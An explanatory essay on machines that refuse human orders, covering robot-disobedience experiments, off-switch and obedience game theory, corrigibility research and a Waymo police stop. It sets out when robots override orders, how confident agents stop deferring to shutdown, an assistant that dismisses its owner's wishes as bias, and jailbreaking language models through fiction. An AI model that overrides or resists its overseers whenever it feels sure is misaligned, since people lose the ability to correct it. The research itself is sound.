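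IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* observed that the robot swaps two of the laws in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which put obeying people above self-preservation. This is only half right, because the robot protected itself only until the person gave it a reason not to. The weakness is that the robot relied on the person's word, and the paper describes no check that anyone was in place to catch it. A false promise would have destroyed one laboratory Nao, but the same rule in a car would let anyone with the right role persuade it to ignore a danger to its passengers.

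### What people do when a robot objects

A robot's refusal is useful only if the person takes notice of it. Briggs and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which participants met a Nao robot as it finished building a tower of red soda cans. Participants then told it, in ordinary speech, which of several coloured towers to knock over. The robot knocked down the other towers without complaint but protested when told to destroy the red one. If the person insisted, it kept protesting and eventually acted distressed, but it obeyed after three repeated requests.

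When the robot protested, nearly all participants who hadn't left the red tower until last sent it to a different tower. Those who came back to the red tower usually ordered its destruction again, but roughly a third to a half of the participants ended the task before the robot ran out of protests. The researchers found the same effect whether the robot had built the tower itself or another robot had, and whether it protested in speech or text. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) reported initial results suggesting that a humanoid body didn't matter much either.

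A person was secretly controlling the robots, so the experiments did not test whether software can choose the right moment to object. The participants also had little to lose by sparing some cans. A police officer dealing with a blocked intersection has more at stake and may be much harder to dissuade.

The wording of a refusal also affects how people judge the robot. In a later experiment, 58 people watched videos of a Pepper robot teaching two people a board game. When one player left the room, the other asked Pepper either for a hint or to check the absent player's wallet for money. Pepper responded with either a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me...") or a rebuke that ended "It's wrong!" Viewers thought the rebuke was too harsh a response to the hint request. There was weaker evidence that they thought the question was too gentle a response to the wallet request.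 Pepper became clearly less likeable only when it rebuked the player for requesting a hint. The researchers expect that only brief, direct refusals will work when time is short or someone could get hurt, but they haven't tested this.

People also care whether the decision was theirs to make. *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Mayol-Cuevas, 2022) describes a robot that the user holds like a power tool while laying red and black tiles in a pattern. When the user tries to pick up one black tile too many, the robot refuses and points to the red stack.

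In another experiment, the robot tracked the user's gaze to predict where they wanted the next piece, then put it in a different but equally valid place. This didn't harm the task, but it frustrated the users. The frustration was intended, because it helped confirm that the robot had predicted correctly. It also suggests that people can resent a harmless override when it hasn't saved them from a mistake.

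### Guide dogs and the plan behind an order

When a guide dog stalls, its handler can tell it to "hop up", which means move on. Trainers teach the dog to ignore this command if moving would be dangerous, for example when a car is coming. This is called intelligent disobedience, and it is necessary because the handler can't see the danger.

In *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) proposed building a robot that could do a guide dog's job. Raising, training and placing a dog takes up to two years and costs over $50,000, and only about 2 percent of blind people work with one. Mirsky and Stone broke intelligent disobedience into five steps, illustrated here with a handler who orders the robot to cross the street as a car approaches.

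1. Global objectives: the robot has standing aims, above all to keep the handler safe.
2. Local objectives: it works out what the handler wants now, which is to reach a certain destination.
3. Plan recognition: it works out how the handler means to get there, in this case by using this crossing rather than another one nearby.
4. Consistency check: it compares the plan with its aims and finds that stepping out now conflicts with safety.
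5. Mediation: it decides what to do about the conflict. It can wait for the car to pass, lead the handler to another crossing or simply refuse to move.

The third step is the main difference from the Tufts design. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) imagines a handler who asks for a turn that is safe in itself but is on a route to a crossing they can't safely manage. The turn would pass all five of Briggs and Scheutz's tests if judged alone, but a robot that had recognised the plan could propose another route before they reached the crossing.

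Plan recognition is the hardest step. Mirsky and Stone thought the software of the time could recognise plans quickly enough only in closed environments with predefined settings, which excludes city streets. They also wanted the robot to be able to physically restrain the handler and have "the last word" in certain dangerous situations. Its designers would then be accountable for the outcome.

Mirsky later adapted the levels of driving automation into a scale for machines in general and matched a form of disobedience to each level.

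| Level | What the machine does on its own | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Repeats a fixed routine | None, though a robot arm that stops because of a faulty motor may look disobedient |
| 1: support | Suggests actions to the user | A grammar checker corrects a critical error after the user has dismissed the suggestion |
| 2: occasional | Handles well-defined parts of a task | A robot vacuum won't carry on towards a small animal |
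| 3: limited | Handles everything in some conditions, and can hand over to a person | A surgical robot pauses a human surgeon's stitching when it detects bleeding |
| 4: full, within constraints | Handles everything, but people can override it | A warehouse robot crosses a restricted zone in an emergency |
| 5: full | Handles everything in all conditions | A farm-management system switches to a crop outside its mission |

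The level 1 example is awkward because Mirsky also writes that the user decides whether to accept a correction at that level. A bigger problem is that the scale ties how far a machine goes in disobeying to how much it can do by itself. A driverless taxi belongs at about level 4, but if it declined an officer's instruction to drive into danger, it would be ignoring a single unsafe order, as a guide dog does at level 2. Disobedience at level 4 would mean breaking one of its own constraints, as in Mirsky's example of a car that exceeds the speed limit because a passenger is having a medical crisis. She considers the deliberation this requires beyond current technology, but a car could be built to refuse a dangerous order without it.

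### Mohammed's bag

In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) applied the five steps to a request harder to judge than a road crossing. They analyzed the case on paper for a challenge at a robotics conference and suggested testing it later with simulations and role-playing games.

Mohammed lives in a care home that bans smoking. He has respiratory problems and depression, and he misses cigarettes. He asks a robot to help him relax by fetching his bag from another room. The robot offers him some nearby chewing gum, but he insists on the bag.

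The robot's global objective is the man's physical and mental health, and its local objective is to help him relax. It concludes from his insistence that he plans to smoke. The consistency check finds a conflict because cigarettes could worsen his breathing, but a refusal could also worsen his depression. In mediation, the robot declines and suggests that he meditate, chew gum or talk to a nurse. If a visitor made the same request, the robot might just say that smoking isn't allowed.

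The third step is the weak point. The robot's model contains only three ways to relax: gum, meditation and smoking. Once Mohammed has turned down the gum and still wants the bag, cigarettes are the only explanation the robot has left. Paster and colleagues concede that the bag might contain a phone he wants for entertainment. A good carer would ask him what he needed from it. The framework allows the robot to ask questions, but in this example the robot takes his insistence as confirmation that he wants to smoke. This rule is risky because people also insist when they have been misunderstood.

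The team acknowledges other limits. The framework leaves designers to decide which values count. It assumes that Mohammed shares the robot's concern for his health, though he may prefer to smoke. It gives no guidance for cases where several people want different things. An honest explanation can also reveal private information, for instance if the robot mentions one resident's illness in front of another.

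### Which refusals can a person override?

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a non-compliant machine is easy to make, because it only has to ignore people. They argue that a responsible refusal must include reasons, and that people must be able to overrule at least some refusals, since machines are sometimes wrong. They describe a life cycle in which an order goes through four checks.

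1. Is it feasible? If not, the machine gives an account of what it tried and what it observed.
2. Is it safe for the user, for the surroundings and for the machine itself? A refusal on these grounds needs a safety analysis.
3. Does it break a legal, ethical or social norm? The machine has to cite the norm and also the reason the norm exists.
4. Is it efficient? The machine may have something more important to do, or another robot may be responsible for the job. It then has to explain how it ranked those responsibilities.

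The machine then accepts the order or refuses it and gives its reasons. If the person contests the refusal, the machine deliberates again. Checking every order this way would be slow, so the researchers suggest ways to limit the checks. The machine could refuse any order on a fixed list without running the checks. It could run them only when a warning threshold is crossed. Or it could check a random sample of orders at first and learn from that sample when to consider refusing.

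Whether the person can force the machine to comply depends on why it refused.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| Not feasible | No |
| Dangerous to the user | Yes |
| Dangerous to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Dangerous to the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

To override a refusal, the user must show that they have the authority and must accept liability. If the machine refused because the order would break a norm, the user must also discuss the order with the machine first, so that they understand what they are about to do.

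The table's safety rows are based on consent, so a user can accept a risk to themselves but not to a worker standing nearby. This is sensible, but Slavkovik and colleagues don't apply it consistently. Their example of danger to the user is a surgeon who insists on a risky operation, but the danger there is to the patient. Earlier in the paper, they conclude that the owner of a robot guide dog should not be able to override its refusal to lead them in front of a car running a red light, yet the table would allow that override.

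Both positions can be defended if the user has to understand the danger before accepting it. A blind pedestrian who doesn't know about an approaching car hasn't accepted the danger, and there's no time to explain it. A person who has heard the warning and had time to think can accept it.

The row on norms is harder to defend. In one of the paper's examples, a robot refuses to send phishing emails because sending them would be wrong. According to the table, the owner can make it send them by accepting liability, even though the people who would be defrauded, like the worker, have not consented. If the fraud counts as a danger to others, the owner can no longer override the refusal, and the same would be true of many other unethical or illegal orders.

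### An officer waves a car onto a flooded road

Suppose a police officer is dealing with a crash at night after a storm. The officer waves a driverless taxi carrying one passenger into a side street, where the road dips under a railway bridge. The officer can't see the dip, but the car's sensors detect water there that may be deep enough to stall the car or float it.

The car passes three of Briggs and Scheutz's tests: it knows how to make the turn, can physically do so and has nothing more urgent to do. If it also recognises the officer as someone whose orders it should follow, which is a legal question as well as a technical one, the order fails on permissibility because driving on might harm somebody. The car declines and gives the reason. If the officer replies that the water is only ankle-deep, the car can treat this as an exception, like the promise to catch the Nao, and make the turn.

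Mirsky and Stone's robot would try to work out what the officer wants to achieve. The officer evidently wants to get traffic away from the crash, and any safe street would do. The car could turn round and leave by another road, or pull in before the dip. This is the most helpful of the three responses if the car has guessed correctly. But the officer may have ruled out the other road because a power line is down across it. If no alternative works and the officer insists, the car makes the final decision.

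Under Slavkovik and colleagues' table, whether the car's refusal can be overridden depends on who counts as the user. The officer gives the order from outside the car, so the danger falls on someone else and the officer can't override the refusal. If the passenger told the car to drive through, the passenger could accept the risk. If the car were empty, the main danger would be to the car itself, and the officer could override the refusal in an emergency.

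| Who insists | Briggs and Scheutz | Mirsky and Stone | Slavkovik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer, with a passenger aboard | Goes if the officer supplies a fact that removes the danger | Looks for another way, and otherwise refuses | Refuses |
| The officer, with the car empty | The same, because harm to the machine also counts | Depends on how its designers rank the car against the officer's needs | Goes in an emergency |
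| The passenger | The same, if the passenger has the right role | Looks for another way, and otherwise refuses | Goes if the passenger accepts liability |

The first design lets new information change the machine's decision, the second a better plan, and the third somebody's authority to accept the risk. A human driver would consider all three. A car should probably give much more weight to an officer who shouts "It's only a puddle, I've just walked through it" than to one who shouts "Go, I'll take responsibility", because the first officer is offering information about the water, and taking responsibility doesn't reduce the danger.

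All three designs also treat refusing as the safe alternative. Refusing is safe for a Nao on a desk, but a car that refuses to enter the side street is still stopped in front of a police officer with traffic behind it. Only Mirsky and Stone's mediation step covers what the machine should do instead, and they leave the details open. Slavkovik and colleagues' design checks whether the ordered action is illegal, but ignoring a traffic officer can be illegal too, so the car would have to compare two possible violations.

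The example also shows how much the designs depend on assumptions about the people involved. Mirsky and Stone's robot has one handler, and the other people it meets are passers-by. Slavkovik and colleagues usually refer to a single user. Briggs and Scheutz distinguish between people by role, but their published rules don't specify what happens when the officer says go and the passenger says stop.

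Most of the designs also assume that the robot perceives the scene correctly, but on a wet night a car's sensors may confuse a flood with a shiny road. Suppose that in every 1,000 diversions, officers wave cars towards a real flood once and towards a road that is merely wet the other 999 times. If the car detects 95 percent of floods and wrongly reports one on 2 percent of wet roads, it would refuse correctly about once and wrongly about 20 times. These numbers are invented, but when the danger is rare, it is hard to prevent wrong refusals from outnumbering correct ones. Most officers who encountered a refusal would therefore be right to think the car was mistaken, though the refusals might still be worthwhile because drowning is much worse than a delay.

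### When the refusal is wrong

Critics object that a machine able to refuse a bad order can also refuse a good one. The researchers have several replies.

Briggs replies that a robot unable to refuse would be worse. In a passage that the host of Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No* reads out, he argues that superintelligent machines are "the least of our worries" for now. The more immediate problem, he says, is simple robots that accidentally harm people or property, often because someone gave a careless order. IEEE Spectrum added that nobody would want a robot or a computer to obey everyone it met. Both points are right, but they show only that a machine should sometimes refuse, and they don't help an officer whose good order it has just rejected.

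Briggs and colleagues suggest that a robot which is unsure whether an order is wrong should soften its response, look for more evidence or ask a question. This would suit the flooded road, where the car could creep forward far enough to measure the water, if there were room and time. However, the same researchers found in other work that asking for clarification about a plainly improper order, instead of rejecting it, could have a bad influence on the person who gave it and on bystanders.

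The override is Slavkovik and colleagues' main protection against wrong refusals. It depends on the person being able to hear the machine's reasons and answer them, which an officer on foot often can't do with a driverless car. An impostor or a careless operator can also use the override, which brings back the danger the refusal was meant to prevent. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that an operator might override a machine to protect themselves while endangering other workers. Making overrides harder would reduce this risk but leave more wrong refusals in place.

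Mirsky develops the objection furthest. She discusses HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that overrides its crew and endangers them, as a failure to put human safety first. She also notes that people already trick language models into ignoring their safety rules by presenting harmful requests as fiction. Someone could similarly trick a machine that can disobey orders into disobeying its own safeguards, so she proposes a second layer of protection around the ability to disobey. Human designers would keep ultimate control, including over the thresholds for disobeying an order.

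Because that control is exercised in advance, it can make wrong refusals rarer but can't correct one while the officer is waiting. Mirsky also recommends that researchers start with fully cooperative uses, such as guide robots, before moving on to more complex areas like law enforcement. Driverless taxis already take orders from police, so their makers have to decide how the cars should handle a bad order before the research has reached that stage.

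## How much should a robot obey? Two mathematical models

The designs for robots that refuse orders consist mostly of rules, and rules alone don't determine how many wrong refusals are worth accepting for each correct one. Two papers from the University of California, Berkeley instead analyze obedience in terms of expected value. In one, a robot can ask a person before it acts, and in the other, it receives a series of orders and learns from them what the person wants.

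### The off-switch game

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would leave the switch alone. The game has one robot, one human and one possible action, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U and the robot doesn't, but U is also the robot's payoff because the robot aims to benefit the human. The robot has three choices.

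- Act at once, without giving the human a chance to intervene. The payoff is U.
- Switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- Defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The human either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

The robot assigns a probability to each possible value of U. Let E[ ] be the average weighted by these probabilities, and max( , ) the larger of two numbers. Acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0, so a robot that can't ask gets max(E[U], 0) at best. A rational human who knows U will approve the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth max(U, 0) for a given U, and E[max(U, 0)] on average.

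Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average can't be less than E[U] or less than 0. So

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

and deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the action when U is negative. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, acting is worth 7 and deferring 9. The more confident robot still gains by deferring, but only 2 over its next-best option, compared with 6 in the first case.

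The result depends on the human's choice carrying information about U. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whether the action was good or bad, waiting for it would be no better than picking the better of the other two options.

### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the toddler's choice is very weak evidence of whether the car should stop.

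Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, represent such mistakes as a probability of choosing wrongly, which can differ between good and bad actions. In the simplest case, the human errs with the same probability *e* either way. In the first example, the human then approves a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

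0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e.

| Probability that U is +10 rather than −20 | Acting | Switching off | Deferring | Deferring is best until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14e | e is about 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 − 11e | e is about 0.18 |

The unsure robot should ask even someone who is right only slightly more than half the time. The confident robot's own guess is right nine times out of ten, so it should ignore a person who is right four times out of five.

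Real people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues capture this by having the human approve the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic the human is. Near zero, the human is almost perfect, and at very high values the choice is a coin toss. They also assume that the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For this case, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that deferring is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

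|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

If σ is 10 and β is 5, the robot defers as long as it expects the action to be worth between −10 and +10. If it learns enough to halve σ, the range shrinks to between −2.5 and +2.5. The robot therefore quickly becomes less deferential as it grows more certain, which is fine if it has learned the right thing. In a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022), one of the researchers imagines an assistant convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream. When the owner asks for chocolate, the assistant concludes that the owner is biased against admitting the truth.

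In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot deferred more but was less useful when its designer exaggerated its uncertainty. The loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence.

### Learning from a series of orders

Police officers directing traffic usually give orders without waiting for a car to propose an action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in each round and chooses whether to follow it.

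Each action has a list of features, φ, which are numbers such as the delay it causes or how close it takes the robot to people. A list of weights, θ, describes how much the human cares about each feature. The reward R for an action is θ·φ, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The human knows θ, and the robot has to infer it from the orders. The human orders each action with a probability proportional to exp(R/β), so good orders are more likely than bad ones, and β again measures how erratic the human is. In the simplified version that Milli and colleagues analyse, the robot's action in one round has no effect on the next.

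They measure two things in round n, where oₙ is the order and aₙ is what the robot does:

- obedience, Oₙ = P(aₙ = oₙ), the probability that the robot does what the human ordered
- autonomy advantage, Aₙ = E[R(aₙ) − R(oₙ)], the average extra reward compared with following the order

A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0. A robot has to disobey sometimes to do better. Milli and colleagues prove five theorems about when disobeying helps.

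1. The optimal robot averages over all the weights that could explain the orders so far, and picks the best action for that average. Its advantage is never negative in any round.
2. Any robot whose estimate of θ settles on the truth eventually gains the largest possible advantage. By then it obeys only as often as the human's orders are optimal.
3. The optimal robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is perfectly rational.
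4. A simpler robot uses the weights that make the orders so far most probable, which statisticians call the maximum likelihood estimate. With a cap on how large the weights can be, it follows the first order if any weights at all would make that order the best choice. No other robot that works by estimating θ is more obedient to the first order, and the optimal robot may be less so.
5. The simpler robot acts the same even if it has the wrong value of β, since this stretches all its estimated weights equally and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The optimal robot has no such protection.

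Their simulations used ten actions, ten features and a β of 2, with weights and features drawn at random. The maximum likelihood robot did better than a blindly obedient one, and its advantage rose towards the maximum as its obedience fell. When the human was more erratic, the advantage ended up higher but took longer to develop, because noisy orders are worse evidence about θ.

The simulations illustrate the theorems, but they aren't evidence about people, because the simulated human follows the formula exactly. A traffic officer may also give a driverless car only two or three orders before the car leaves. The robot's response to the first order therefore matters more than its behaviour after hundreds of rounds, which favours the simpler robot.

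### What happens when the robot leaves something out

All five theorems assume that the robot knows which features matter. When Milli and colleagues removed some of these features from the robot's model, it became less obedient than it should have been and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient than a robot with the correct list, but it still did better than a blindly obedient one.

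This happens because the robot can follow an order only if some set of weights makes that order the best choice. Suppose it compares ten actions by delay alone. Depending on the weight, the best action is either the one with the least delay or the one with the most, so the robot can never follow an order to take any of the other eight. If it compares the same ten actions on ten unrelated features, each action is the best choice under some set of weights. A robot therefore has to attribute many orders to human error if its list of features is short, but almost none if the list is long.

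An officer might hold a car at a green light because firefighters are about to drag a hose across an empty junction. Suppose the car's planner scores only delay, collisions and traffic violations, and its designers allow only weights that count each of these as bad. No such weights can explain the order, because going seems at least as good as waiting on all three. Adding a feature for keeping space clear around emergency crews would make the order reasonable. But with a richer model, the robot will also follow more bad orders until it has learned which features are irrelevant.

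Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, then counts how many of those orders its model would have agreed with if each had been the first it received. A maximum likelihood robot with the right features should agree with nearly all of them. If it doesn't, its model is probably missing features, and it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. A car company could run a similar check on recordings of officers directing traffic before letting its cars refuse any orders.

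### Misheard orders and hidden facts

The error rate *e* in the off-switch game covers human mistakes, but a car can also misread a correct signal. If the officer is wrong with probability *h* and the car misreads the signal with probability *m*, and these errors are independent, the car receives the wrong answer when exactly one of them happens:

e = h(1 − m) + m(1 − h).

With h at 5 percent and m at 15 percent, e is 18.5 percent, and most of that error is the car's own. This is just over the limit for the confident robot in the table, so a car that confident should act on its own judgment even though the officer is right 95 percent of the time.

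*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) turns this into a general criticism. In its example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking straight away is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the assistant always learns her true preference. If the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2 percent, the assistant does better by not asking. At any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot will stop deferring.

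Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. Listening to Alice can't hurt the assistant as long as it can ignore her answer, and with a 2 percent error rate it would book the hotel whatever she said. So whether a robot defers depends on its starting beliefs, which may be as hard to get right as its goals. Uncertainty still makes deference more likely, but doesn't guarantee it. Neth adds that a robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people would want a car to do, may sometimes prefer to avoid information.

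A different problem arises when the robot knows things the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files from a person's computer. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code works on. All four combinations are equally likely.

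| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, for an average of 1. If it runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The average rises even though nobody has made a mistake, because the assistant knows that running the old code can do little harm, and the person can't tell which code it has.

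A driverless car and an officer often each know something the other doesn't. The car's sensors may detect water under a bridge, while the officer knows about a fallen power line. Garber and colleagues found a simple answer only for cases where one side knows everything the other knows, and that side can then decide alone. When neither side does, giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, sometimes makes the robot defer less. The exchange never lowers the best payoff they can achieve together, so adding a speaker to a driverless car could improve the outcome while making the car less obedient.

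### Seconds to decide and several people giving orders

The original game has no penalty for asking, but a car waiting for an answer may be blocking a street. Suppose each second of waiting loses 0.1 points and the human is wrong 5 percent of the time. For the confident robot, asking is worth 8.45 points before subtracting the penalty for waiting, and acting is worth 7, so it should wait no more than 14.5 seconds. The unsure robot should wait up to 53 seconds before switching off. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars kept waiting for remote assistants as the queue grew, which makes sense only if the penalty for waiting is close to zero.

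Freedman and Gleave show that a robot can also stop deferring when the game is repeated. Their robot has 100 rounds and two actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. The robot does better by staying on and proposing the other action in the next round, so it ignores the order. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", fixes this, because a shutdown order then means neither action is worth taking. An officer's raised palm can be just as ambiguous, since it may mean "not that way" or "don't move until I tell you".

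Both Berkeley models have only one human. A second is easy to add if both people want the same thing. Suppose going is good with probability 0.6, as in the first example. An officer who is wrong 5 percent of the time waves the car on, while a remote assistant who is wrong 20 percent of the time tells it to stay. The odds that going is good start at 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The officer's signal multiplies them by 0.95/0.05 and the assistant's by 0.2/0.8, which brings them to about 7 to 1. Going is then worth about 6.3, so the car should go.

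This calculation treats the disagreement as a sign that somebody is mistaken. But an officer may want the lane clear while a passenger wants to reach the airport, and both can be right about what they want. The car then has no single U to estimate, and more evidence won't settle whose wishes it should serve.

Agrawal and colleagues analysed pairs of robots and found that two robots that would each defer when alone may not defer together. Individual deference carries over to the pair if the values of their actions simply add together, but it can fail if the actions interfere with each other. Driverless cars at a blocked junction interfere in this way, because one car moving into a gap may clear the road while two get stuck.

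### When half-obeying is the worst choice

In both models, the robot either carries out an action or doesn't, but a car takes several seconds to cross a junction and can stop partway.

Suppose a car is waiting at a stop line with an ambulance behind it, and an officer appears to wave the car across. Crossing lets the ambulance through if the wave was meant for the car, but puts the car in the path of the cross traffic if the wave was meant for that traffic. The payoffs below are invented and are measured relative to staying at the line.

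| What the car does | The wave was for this car | The wave was for others | Average if the car is 90% sure | Average if it is 60% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses completely | +10 | −20 | +7 | −2 |
| Stays at the line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops halfway | −15 | −25 | −16 | −19 |

Reward is not proportional to obedience here, because a car that stops halfway blocks the ambulance and the side street, or stands in front of moving traffic. Whichever way the officer meant the wave, this is worse than obeying fully or not at all, so it is the worst choice at any level of confidence.

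A sensible planner would not choose this outcome from the start, but it could reach it in two steps. At the line, the car's confidence is 90 percent, so it sets off. Halfway across, the officer turns away and the car's confidence falls to 60 percent. Finishing the crossing now seems to be worth −2. If the software scores stopping as 0 wherever the car is, the car stops, although stopping there is actually worth −19.

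Setting the value of switching off to 0 is harmless in the off-switch game, because the robot decides only once and the values of its other options can be measured relative to switching off. It is a mistake for a planner to keep using the same 0 after the car has moved. Garber and colleagues avoid this mistake by letting the payoff for stopping depend on the situation. The Waymo that slowed almost to a halt beside a suspect in Los Angeles may have had this problem, if it was trying to pull over.

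Blending two plans can also produce half-obedience. Some remote-control systems combine a person's input with the robot's prediction of what the person wants, and a blend of "cross" and "stay" could leave a car in the middle of the junction. Milli and colleagues suggest a safer mixture for a robot that isn't sure of its model. In each round, it either obeys completely or follows its own judgment completely, and it obeys less often over time. But their rounds are independent, so a car that chose again every half second could still start and stop its way across the junction.

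Carrying out part of an order can be sensible if the car gains useful information and can still back out, as when it edges towards a flooded dip to measure the depth. At a junction, the car should decide whether to go before it reaches the line. Once stopping has become worse than finishing, uncertainty alone is a poor reason to stop, but a person in the way or a shouted "stop" is a good one.

### Should a stop order depend on the robot's beliefs?

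The off-switch result relies on the robot having reasonable beliefs and goals. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the first version of any advanced system may contain errors, and that people need to be able to redirect it anyway. According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, Carey wanted shutdown commands to work under weaker assumptions, such as one small verified module functioning correctly.

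Later proposals also try to make obedience depend less on a good guess about human preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch game assumes a machine that already aims to serve the human, and that building one is an unsolved problem. It offers a method that can be applied to any goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves guarantees for a robot that doesn't share all of the human's information. Agrawal and colleagues describe the robot's goals as strictly ranked, so success at a lower goal can't make up for failing a higher one.

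Uncertainty still matters if a designer stays with the original approach. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfect, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. The paper therefore warns against building robots on learned models that don't account for their uncertainty.

A small verified module is attractive for a car because engineers can test it thoroughly, and an officer could stop the car regardless of what the planner computed. But if the module stopped the car immediately, wherever it was, the result could be the bottom row of the table. *Corrigibility Transformation* cites a 2023 paper by Carey and Everitt that also requires shutting down to cause no harm. For a car, that could mean clearing the junction before stopping. The module would need to detect where the car is and whether the way out is clear, but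 it wouldn't need to work out what the officer values.

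## Police, passenger or company: whose order should count

A module that obeys every stop order still needs a rule about who may give one. On 6 July 2026 in San Mateo, south of San Francisco, Waymo itself ordered one of its cars to stop. Two 15-year-old boys were riding in the car when Waymo's staff saw on the interior camera what looked like a gun.

According to KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026), the staff told police that the boys were passing a black firearm back and forth and hiding it from passers-by, and that the gun had recoiled. The staff also thought the boys were drunk. The car pulled into a shopping centre parking lot, and the staff told the boys the car was having problems. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo reports teen riders for bad behavior* (2026) describes a video in which at least five officers with raised weapons approach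 with a police dog.

The gun was a toy that fires Orbeez, soft beads that absorb water. Police also found an open container of alcohol. They handed the boys over to their parents and left the decision on charges to the district attorney.

### Who gave the orders in San Mateo

The boys' authority to send the car to their destination came from a booking. Waymo could overrule them because it controlled the car, and it did so because people on the street appeared to be in danger. The police could legally detain the boys, but they knew only what Waymo had told them. Only Waymo's staff had seen inside the car, so if they mistook a toy for a gun, the officers would act on the same mistake.

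It's less clear who decided to stop the car. NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) reports a police account that Waymo's systems detected the behaviour, and the company then disabled the car and contacted police. Stumpf's *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids* reports that Waymo staff phoned 911 at about 2 pm and police then coordinated the stop with them. KIRO 7's *Waymo car delivers misbehaving teens to California police* (2026) quotes police spokesperson Jeanine Luna as saying that Waymo had disabled the car "for us" where officers could set up safely.

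The sequence matters because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures, restrains the government, not private companies. Waymo did what a taxi driver might do if it stopped the car on its own initiative, but a court could treat the stop as a police seizure if the police directed it. The stop would probably be lawful either way, since a report of someone firing from a moving car is a strong reason to stop it.

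Accounts also conflict over whether the boys could leave. KIRO 7, citing a local station, reported that Waymo had locked the doors. Luna denied this in the Associated Press's *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (2026), saying the boys "had every ability to exit". But a passenger who thinks the car has broken down has less reason to get out than one who knows police are coming.

Police told CNN, which Stumpf cites, that this "ruse" gave officers time to get into position. It may have kept a possible gunman from walking into a shopping centre. It also gave the boys no warning, and a boy holding a black toy gun when armed officers arrive is in serious danger. Telling them to put everything down and wait would have reduced that danger but given them a chance to run. With a suspected gun, either choice is defensible. If the staff had seen only drinking, the deception would be much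 harder to justify.

The privacy objection is partly about what passengers expect. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told NPR that being in a car without another person "makes you think it's private". Alessandro Acquisti of MIT doubted that passengers know how the company will use its recordings. He also warned that companies could use a duty to report crime as a pretext for collecting identifiable data indiscriminately.

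The security expert Bruce Schneier compared the cameras to a taxi driver watching the back seat in the mirror. The comparison is a good defence of Waymo watching passengers, particularly when someone seems to be firing out of the window, but it's a weaker defence of keeping the video. A driver who looks in the mirror makes no recording that police can request, whereas San Mateo's police later requested Waymo's video.

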